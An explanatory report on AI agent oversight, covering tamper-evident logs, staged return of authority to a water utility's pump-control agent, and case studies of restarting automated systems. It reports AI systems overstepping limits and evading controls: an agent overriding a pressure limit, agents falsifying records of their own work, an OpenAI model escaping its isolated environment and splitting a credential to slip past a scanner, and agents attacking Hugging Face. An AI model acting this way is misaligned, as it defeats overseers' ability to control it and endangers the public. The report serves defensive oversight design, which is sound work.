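Inaccurate clocks can ruin an otherwise complete log. CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, published for federal agencies in August 2026, lists unreliable timestamps among the defects that can make a log useless in an incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. If the pump controller's clock were three minutes slow, its own log would date the new limit to 02:14, before either refusal, and the agent would seem to have raised the limit before it met any obstacle. All the devices should therefore take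 their time from one source, and the log server should add its own time when an entry arrives.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log is tamper-evident if others can detect later changes to it. The usual method relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

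h(i) = H(h(i − 1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i and h(i) is its fingerprint. If someone changes 7.0 bar to 6.0 in entry 184,220, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first mismatch at the altered entry.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a free tool by Brian Kuan that keeps such a chain for AI agents. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. But whoever holds the whole file can delete a day's entries and recalculate all the later fingerprints to produce a new, consistent chain. To prevent this, an outside witness has to store the number of entries and the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. This argument is sound, though Kuan has a financial interest in it because he hopes to fund his work by selling a witness service.

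The interval between fingerprints matters. If the witness stores one at 02:00 and the next at 03:00, someone can rewrite the 02:17 entry until 03:00 without causing a mismatch. A fingerprint is short enough that the utility could easily send one every minute.

Checking one old entry in a chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every fingerprint after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The log software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one is left, the root. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the utility supplies three fingerprints: the one for entry 4, the combined one for entries 1 and 2, and the combined one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor calculates the fingerprint of entry 3, combines it with these three, and compares the result with the root that the witness stored.

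Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The utility could therefore prove to a regulator that the override entry is genuine without handing over the rest of the log.

Neither method can show that an event was recorded in the first place, or recorded truthfully. If the agent's software falsely writes "limit unchanged" at 02:17, a hash chain will protect that entry as well as it would a true one.

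TRACE, an open specification that the Linux Foundation introduced in August 2026, addresses part of this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, it uses the processor's security features to provide evidence of which software ran and which policies applied. Such a record could show that the supplier had not replaced the model without telling the utility, but not what happened to the pressure in the pipes.

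### Records outside the agent's reach

In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software updates can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

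Agents may also interfere with records unprompted. METR found in August 2026 that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own work and had sometimes succeeded. A permission setting on the agent's own server is weak protection because it could be misconfigured, and NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit such misconfigurations frequently.

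If the agent can't write to the log, other software has to do it. The utility could put a gateway program between the agent and the pump controller. The gateway would record each command before passing it on, so the agent couldn't act through it without leaving an entry. It would send its entries to a separate log server that offers no way to change them. *Protect Security Logs* (2024), advice to water utilities from the US Environmental Protection Agency, recommends including logs in the utility's standard backups, so that staff can still read them if the original computer is lost.

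The gateway knows only what it sent. The pump controller keeps its own record of what it received, which is why the Mitiga executive in TechRadar recommends using the receiving system's log as independent evidence. If a supplier hosts the agent, this may also be the only detailed record in the utility's own hands. Comparing the records can reveal several kinds of problem:

| Mismatch | Possible explanations |
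|---|---|
| The gateway recorded a command but the controller did not | The network lost the command, or one of the two logs is wrong |
| The controller recorded a change but the gateway did not | The agent has another route to the controller, someone else used its account, or an entry is missing |
| Both recorded the same change but the gauges disagree | A valve stuck, a gauge is faulty, or both logs are wrong |

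Even comparing daily counts is useful. If the gateway recorded 40 changes and the controller recorded 41, someone has to explain the extra one, which a hash chain on the gateway's log would not have revealed.

Engineers can also check the logs against the tank's water level, because the volume pumped must equal the rise in the tank plus what the town used. Suppose the logs show the pumps delivering 450 cubic metres an hour for two hours, while the town used 200 an hour. A tank that holds 2,000 cubic metres should have gained 500, or 25% of its capacity. If the level rose by 30%, the pumps actually delivered about 500 an hour. This check finds only large discrepancies, since a leak or a poor estimate of demand could hide a small one. The electricity company's meter provides another record, which the agent cannot access.

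These records are independent only if no single fault or intruder can corrupt them all. If the gateway, the controller's log and the gauge readings are all on one server, anyone with its administrator password can alter the records so that they agree.

### Can investigators rely on recorded reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. The National Law Review reports that the US agencies recommend keeping this reasoning along with the tool calls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted more monitoring of this kind. A line such as "the limit is blocking pump 4, so I will raise it" could save investigators weeks.

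But written reasoning can leave out what influenced a decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not apply to the utility's agent. More recently, though, Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation of its own incidents based on its models' written reasoning.

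An admission in the agent's logged reasoning is therefore better evidence than an omission. If the agent wrote before the override that the limit was in its way, investigators have a specific claim to test, one that the supervisor's later questions cannot have influenced. If the reasoning doesn't mention the limit, the limit may still have played a part.

Recorded reasoning can also trigger an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging discrepancies between what an agent says it will do and what it does. If the agent writes that it will stay below 6.0 bar and then requests 7.0, the supervisor needs to know, whatever the explanation. The alarm would miss the same request from an agent whose reasoning never mentions pressure, so it can only supplement a check on the commands.

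Other tools are meant to explain a model's decisions, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology. CISA's logging architecture treats anything an AI system produces when it analyses logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record. The utility should treat the model's reasoning similarly and keep it beside the commands and readings it refers to. The log should also record whether the supplier provided the full reasoning or only a summary, because a summary may leave out something important.

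### More entries than anyone can read

Suppose each schedule change produces 25 log entries, including sensor readings, requests and replies. The agent's 40 changes a day then produce 1,000 entries, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at one a minute. Help Net Security makes a similar calculation for the attack on Hugging Face, which Kuan puts at roughly 17,600 actions. At the same pace, a responder would need to read for 12 days without a break. METR had more than 1,000 very long transcripts from the same incident and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

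The utility can use ordinary software to pick out refused requests, changes outside the permitted list and mismatches between logs. People can read all of those, plus a random sample of the rest. If they read 5% of the schedule changes, they have a 5% chance of seeing any particular bad one, and a 46% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 12 times a year at least once. A sample can therefore reveal recurring problems that no rule covers, but it will usually miss a single override.

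Summaries save time but should not replace the original entries. If a report says only that the pressure averaged 5.5 bar overnight, readers could miss 20 minutes at 6.6. CISA's architecture warns that summarised data may be inadequate as soon as an analyst begins to investigate, according to Help Net Security. To save money, it suggests instead keeping some data immediately searchable and moving older data to cheaper storage. It also suggests protecting data that may be needed as evidence from any change.

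### How long to keep the log

The EPA describes six months as a common retention period for logs. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. It accompanies *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, a May 2026 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) that also covers operational technology. A town's utility doesn't have to follow it, but CISA encourages infrastructure operators to use its architecture as a benchmark.

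Six months may be too short a time to keep log entries. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. If the agent misbehaves only during heatwaves, the utility needs at least two summers of entries to see the pattern. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a year's 365,000 entries at two kilobytes each would take up less than one gigabyte, though recording the agent's full reasoning could take far more.

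Privacy is a better reason to limit retention, because entries can contain staff names, shift patterns and customers' addresses. In the National Law Review, Epstein Becker Green advise organisations to work out before an incident how to reconcile the US agencies' advice on preserving evidence with privacy and data-minimisation duties.

Halo-record replaces the values in a command with fingerprints and keeps a redacted summary. It finds personal data by looking for common formats, so it would probably recognise a phone number but could miss "the dialysis patient at the end of Mill Lane". A plain fingerprint can also reveal the value it is meant to hide. A pressure between 0 and 20 bar, recorded in steps of 0.1, has only 201 possible values, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match. The same method works on phone numbers but takes more computing.

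The utility could instead leave pump commands readable and store personal details in a separate file. The hash chain would contain only a fingerprint of each detail, calculated with a random number added to make the detail hard to guess from the fingerprint. When the retention period ends, staff could delete the details and the random numbers without breaking the chain.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

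Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. These duties start in December 2027 for water supply, and the pump agent might not count as high-risk.

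The Act sets a detailed minimum list of log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, refused requests or recorded reasoning. A utility might therefore comply even if its log couldn't show which of the three possible causes led to the override. NIST may provide more detailed guidance. It plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guide, SP 800-92, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

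The words "under their control" also leave a gap for any utility that rents its agent, because the supplier holds the records of the model version and the reasoning, while the utility holds the controller's log and the gauge readings. The utility's contract should require the supplier to send copies of its records every day, so that the utility has them before any dispute over fault.

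## How should authority be returned in stages?

Staged authority means that an operator returns an AI agent's permission to act in steps, with conditions for moving up and for moving back down. The water utility can begin by letting its agent calculate schedules that nobody carries out, and the utility may decide to stop well before restoring all the agent's former authority.

### Scales of automation

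In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 people do everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to people.

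Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 into a model of types as well as levels of automation, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and each stage can have its own level of automation. The pump agent reads gauges, forecasts demand, chooses a schedule and starts pumps. If its forecast was good on the night of the override, the utility could let it keep forecasting and have a person choose the schedule.

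Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what remains for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What this might mean at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The supervisor plans the pumping and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share the planning, and she can take over its part at any time |
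| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for her views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks her only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and press an emergency stop, but has no other control |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. Better benchmark scores for a supplier's new model are therefore no reason to supervise the agent less.

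The utility's contract should list what the agent may do rather than ask for a "level 3 agent", because different autonomy scales have conflicting labels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of these scales. On one, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the "consultant" at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative.

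Autonomy is also separate from permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction in a scale whose second level lets an agent propose actions but not carry them out, and rules can still cap the value of what it proposes. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. Access controls determine what the pump agent can use, but the utility still has to decide how closely people will supervise each of its actions.

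### Setting authority for each task

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. At the utility, the result might look like this:

| Task | Worst likely result of a mistake | Can staff reverse it? | Most authority allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | A costly schedule | Yes, with a new forecast | Independent action |
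| Small changes in pump speed | Wasted electricity | Yes, within minutes | Independent action within limits |
| Starting and stopping pumps | A pressure wave in old pipe | Not if the pipe cracks | Action with a veto period |
| Letting the tank fall below 40% | Too little water for a fire | Only over several hours | Action after approval |
| Changing the pressure limit | A burst main | No | None |

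If the agent had a single level of authority for all tasks, thousands of harmless speed changes could qualify it to run down the tank. Its record on each task should therefore count only towards its authority for that task.

Some failures, however, are relevant to other tasks. A bad forecast counts mainly against the agent's forecasting, but an attempt to change the pressure limit should reduce its authority over everything.

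The right level of authority can also change from hour to hour. Starting a pump is routine on most days but dangerous while a crew is repairing the main. The utility could limit the agent to giving advice during repairs, fires and heatwaves.

### A five-step ladder

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing step by step. Operators should use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's scope and when to roll it back after failures. The guidance gives no durations or sample sizes.

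After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice and added that autonomy should increase only "as confidence and assurance measures mature". The utility should base promotion on assurance, meaning evidence that the agent deserves it, rather than on confidence.

A ladder for the agent could have five steps:

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence the step produces | What a failure could still cost |
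|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Calculate schedules from live data, for comparison only | Forbidden requests, and schedules that would have broken a rule | Staff time, and any data the agent leaks |
| Advice | Propose a schedule, which a person may enter by hand | How often staff change or reject proposals, and why | A bad schedule that a person adopts |
| Action after approval | Send each command once a person approves it | How the pumps and pipes respond | A bad command that a person approves without checking |
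| Action with a veto period | Send each command after a delay, unless someone stops it | How often staff have to intervene | A bad command that nobody notices in time |
| Bounded independent action | Send commands within limits the controller enforces | A long record that includes rare conditions | Any harm the limits allow |

People still have more control at the top step than at Feng and colleagues' level 5, because the supervisor can take back a single pump without shutting down the agent.

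Approval and veto differ most when the supervisor is busy. If she is on the phone about a leak, a command that needs approval waits, but a command with a veto period takes effect when the period ends. Suppose she looks at the screen every 30 minutes and the veto period is 10 minutes. She will see only about a third of the commands in time, or 13 of the day's 40. The period has to be longer than the usual gap between checks, or an alarm has to sound for each command. However, a long delay means that the command takes effect based on an older forecast. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

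### Working through the ladder

Before the agent enters shadow mode, the utility needs a confirmed cause, a tested repair and a controller that rejects changes to the pressure limit. The figures below are illustrative, and another plant would need its own:

| Step | Minimum trial | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 30 days, 1,200 schedules | No forbidden requests, and an explanation for every schedule that would have broken a rule |
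| Advice | 30 days, 1,200 schedules | No forbidden requests, and no rejections for safety reasons in the last two weeks |
| Action after approval | 75 days, 3,000 changes | No forbidden requests, and staff caught at least 19 of 20 planted errors |
| Action with a veto period | 75 days, 3,000 changes | No forbidden requests, and no emergency takeover that the agent caused |
| Bounded independent action | No end date | A yearly decision on whether to continue |

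Trials of this length are weak evidence about a fault that appears one night a month, even if they contain no forbidden request. Before each promotion, engineers should therefore also test the agent on simulated difficult nights, with the authority it would have at the next step.

The planted errors test the staff. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. At the utility, an engineer would occasionally replace a proposal with a dangerous one, and the software would discard it if anyone approved it. If staff caught 19 of 20, the utility could be 95% confident that they catch at least 78% of such errors.

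The four trials take 210 days. If shadow mode starts on 1 October, the agent could begin acting independently on 29 April. But the utility's safety case covers only October to April, and the agent would not have run through a summer. It should go back to giving advice from May until engineers have extended the safety case and seen how the agent performs in hot weather.

The October 2026 US guidance recommends a structured risk assessment before deployment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. One named person should then make the decision. At the utility this could be the operations director, who would sign each promotion after reading written opinions from a control engineer and a night-shift supervisor. The director's bonus should not depend on the electricity bill.

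The supplier should not be able to give the agent more authority by switching on a feature remotely. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep control over when AI features in their equipment are enabled or disabled. The agent should have no say in the decision either. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users, gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

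Demotion needs no meeting. Anyone on shift can demote the agent, and some events should do it automatically:

| Event | Immediate result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a forbidden setting, even if the controller refuses | Out of service for all tasks |
| The command records disagree | Out of service until someone explains the mismatch |
| The simple controller has to take over | Down to advice for pump control |
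| Staff reject three schedules in a day for safety reasons | Down one step for scheduling |
| Staff miss two planted errors | Down to advice, because approval is no longer protecting the pumps |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Back to shadow mode |

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a simple version of such a rule. In its "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action. If that system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the tool goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The utility should demote its agent further after a forbidden request, because people may approve actions without checking them carefully.

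The fresh start after a change follows from a proposal by Feng and colleagues. Their certificates would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and would lapse when its model, tools or environment changed. A minor update could go through a faster review. With monthly updates, though, the agent would hardly get beyond shadow mode if it started again each time. To avoid this, the utility can keep the old version at its present step while the new one runs in shadow mode beside it. If the old version has a dangerous security weakness, the utility will have to use the level switches in the meantime.

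### Quick demotion and slow promotion

The utility should reduce the agent's authority as soon as it suspects a fault, but restore it only when there is evidence that the agent is sound. If the agent saves $60 a day on electricity and a burst main costs $200,000, keeping a sound agent out of service for a week costs $420, while leaving a faulty one in charge could cost more than nine years of savings.

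Returning authority slowly also protects the utility from staff trusting the system again too soon, because their trust can recover long before a rare fault has had time to reappear.

However, slow promotion can make people reluctant to demote the agent. The supervisor may hesitate to press the button if doing so sends the agent back to the start of a seven-month process, especially if her manager is keen on the savings. The utility can avoid this by separating a pause from a demotion. Anyone may pause the agent without giving a reason. If an engineer confirms within two days that something else caused the problem, such as a faulty gauge, the agent returns to its previous step and keeps its record. Otherwise the pause becomes a demotion. Someone should review how many pauses end with a harmless explanation, because a manager in a hurry to restore the agent could find one every time.

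### What the lower steps cannot show

In shadow mode, the agent never deals with the results of its own decisions. Suppose staff keep the tank at least 60% full, while the agent would let it fall to 45% before the cheap electricity starts. Every shadow schedule would begin from the safer level staff maintained. The utility could run the trial for a year without seeing how the agent handles a low tank, which was one of the conditions on the night of the override.

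A simulator can fill part of this gap by running the agent's schedules on a simulated tank. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test systems, then moving to more realistic ones that include real hardware, before testing in production. But a simulator will reproduce a sticking valve or a leaking joint only if engineers have thought to include it.

An agent's good behaviour when little is at stake may also not predict how it will behave when the stakes are higher. Most changes in pump speed can be made well within every limit, so they give the agent no reason to get around one, but draining the tank before a storm might. The utility has even less reason to expect consistency from software it barely understands than from a person, who may be as honest with large sums as with small ones.

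Evaluation awareness is a problem here too, because the agent may be able to tell which step it is on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy. The utility can remove one obvious clue by giving the agent the same instructions on every step and having separate software control whether its commands reach the pumps. The agent could still infer from the tank level that it is in shadow mode.

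Each promotion is therefore partly a new experiment. The utility should schedule it for a quiet weekday, with a full tank and extra staff, and try it on one pump before extending it to the other three.

### Approving without looking

Approval is a safeguard only if people examine what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

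Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only six of those. Together, the check and the people would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding human approval hardly helped. The commands that the check missed must have been harder for people to recognise too, because people caught just 5% of them.

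Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. A supervisor responsible for a town's water might check requests more carefully, particularly if they arrive every 36 minutes instead of every few seconds. But the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot fully explain their misses. The utility should test its own staff with planted errors before it relies on their approval as a safeguard.

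Asking the supervisor for fewer, more meaningful approvals may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the difference doesn't show that people catch 13 times as many dangers. The supervisor could spend half an hour examining one plan for the day instead of five minutes on each of 40 changes. The agent would need new approval to depart from the plan by more than a set amount.

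Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. In the experiment, the automated check let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, so it could not replace the fixed limits in the pump controller.

Without firm rules, users tend to give agents more authority on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By the summer, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a powerful type of command. The utility's approval screen should not have a "don't ask again" button, because a tired supervisor could use it to make a decision that belongs to the operations director.

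Anthropic interprets the change more favourably. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so the figures don't show that they notice dangerous actions in time. Supervising this way may be sensible in software development, where programmers can undo most of their work. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample seemed irreversible, and nearly half of that sample was software engineering. The approach is less suitable where an action can cause permanent damage, such as a cracked pipe, before the supervisor interrupts.

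### Permanent limits and retirement

Not every agent needs to reach the top of the ladder eventually. Feng and colleagues point out that more autonomy doesn't necessarily make an agent better. Anthropic argues that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, based partly on tests of the length of tasks models can complete. It acknowledges that these tests involve no real-world consequences. The tests also don't measure whether a model will stay within its limits, which was the concern after the override.

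The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest when people are too slow to control the process. At the utility, most of the benefit comes from having a good schedule, even if a person approves it. Suppose the supervisor earns $40 an hour and spends half an hour approving the daily plan. That costs $20, leaving $40 of the agent's $60 saving. Independent action would save at most another $20 a day. If a burst main costs $200,000, independent action is worthwhile only if it adds less than one burst every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A trial of a few months can't show that the added risk is that low. The utility would have to rely on the relief valve and other protections, or settle for approving the plan each day.

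Some limits should be permanent, however well the agent behaves. The agent should never be able to change the pressure limit, because it gains little from that power and could do great damage with it. The utility might allow a higher pressure after replacing the old pipe, but engineers would make that change. A permanent limit also spares staff from arguing every few months about whether to give the agent more authority.

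Retiring the agent is sometimes the better choice. If staff spend five minutes checking each change during the advice and approval steps, they will spend about 350 hours over 105 days. At $40 an hour, that costs $14,000, or nearly eight months of the agent's savings. An agent that needs a new trial every year may not be worth keeping even if it never misbehaves again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value processes. A simple timer, for example, could run the pumps to fill the tank when electricity is cheap, with the level switches as a backup.

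Before the trial starts, the utility should write down what would end it for good, because after seven months of work and $14,000 of staff time, managers will be tempted to give the agent one more chance. The utility might retire the agent if the agent makes another forbidden request after a repair meant to prevent one, if the supplier refuses to keep the model version fixed or share its logs, or if staff can no longer run the pumps without the agent. In the last case, the agent has to stay until staff have relearned how.

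## What happened when organisations resumed after losing trust?

Few organisations have published anything as detailed as the utility's five-step ladder, but several have restarted an automated system after it hurt someone or exceeded its limits. The questions for each case are who decided to restart it, on what evidence, what had changed, how much authority the system got back, and what happened afterwards. The older cases are most useful for the last question because enough time has passed to answer it.

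### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, to cancer clinics in the 1980s. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that indicated the position of a turntable, which moved different equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. AECL changed the design and claimed that the new one was at least 100,000 times safer. Hospitals kept using the machines, and four more overdoses followed. Three of those patients died from complications.

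Even if the calculation was right about the switch, it did not cover the software, which caused later overdoses. The Therac-25 at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients before it overdosed one in March 1986. AECL's engineers tested it for a day without reproducing the fault, and told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed someone else. The clinic's physicist and the operator then experimented until they could trigger the fault at will. It appeared only when the operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly, as experienced operators did.

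As a stopgap, AECL had clinics disable the key that operators used to go back and edit. A different software error then caused the overdose of January 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and if the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped a position check. The final repairs included hardware that could stop the beam without the computer. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but separate circuits blocked the overdose, and no injuries from the error are known.

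### The 737 MAX, in 2018 and in 2020

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, an automatic control, moved the tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor's readings were wrong. MCAS pushed the nose down again each time the pilots pulled it up, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

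The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, but ordered airlines to tell pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS uncorrected. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The second crash, in Ethiopia, came 132 days after the first and killed 157 people. The crew switched off the motor, but they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying and apparently switched the motor back on.

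The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The MCAS that returned to service in November 2020 had much less authority:

- It compares two sensors, and does not act if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.
- It cannot move the tail so far that pilots are unable to counter it by pulling back on the control column.

The FAA also required simulator training, rerouted wiring, and a sensor test and test flight for each stored aircraft. European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators did their own reviews, and the European regulator gave its approval two months after the FAA.

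No later crash is known to have involved MCAS. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA's long review had covered the aircraft's controls but not the quality of Boeing's assembly work.

In 2018 the FAA changed the pilots' instructions but left MCAS as it was. In 2020 it required changes to MCAS, which made safety depend less on a crew reacting correctly within seconds. The FAA made both decisions, so having a regulator in charge cannot explain why the second turned out better.

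### Cruise's staged return

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some meetings. It also found that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

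The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

Cruise came back in steps much like the utility's. In April 2024 its staff began driving cars by hand in Phoenix to map the roads, and from May the cars drove themselves with a safety driver on board. In December, before any driverless service had restarted, General Motors stopped funding the taxis. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so its decision isn't evidence that the cars were still dangerous or that returning authority in stages doesn't work. But although Cruise had recalled 950 cars to update their software within about five weeks of the accident, more than a year later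 it had not persuaded California to trust it again and restore its driverless permits.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 AI developers have faced similar decisions about models in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company gave a limited number of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it. In one case, researchers had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, after a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole credential.

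Before restoring access, OpenAI built tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a shared machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

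OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention. Outsiders first learned of the failures, the pause and the return in the same post. A day later, OpenAI identified its models as the source of the July attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the main training runs, and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. The restored access may have been sound even while agents elsewhere in the company were breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

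### The August pause

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then approved such work one job at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

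On 7 August OpenAI also delayed Astra, a forthcoming model that might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new rules. OpenAI isolates untrusted code more strictly and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. So an hour could pass before anyone stops the agents. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, they could take a few hundred actions in that time. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing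 cost of the work it covers, so OpenAI has a continuing reason to reduce it.

OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, reports a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest of the original hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

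That is encouraging evidence about Astra, though its strength depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and whether Astra recognised the trap. The result also came from a model that OpenAI had already trained, not from the later one that the restarted run was meant to produce.

### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused frontier training again. The August restart had failed by OpenAI's own standard, but the response was much faster than in July, when the agents' attack went on for days.

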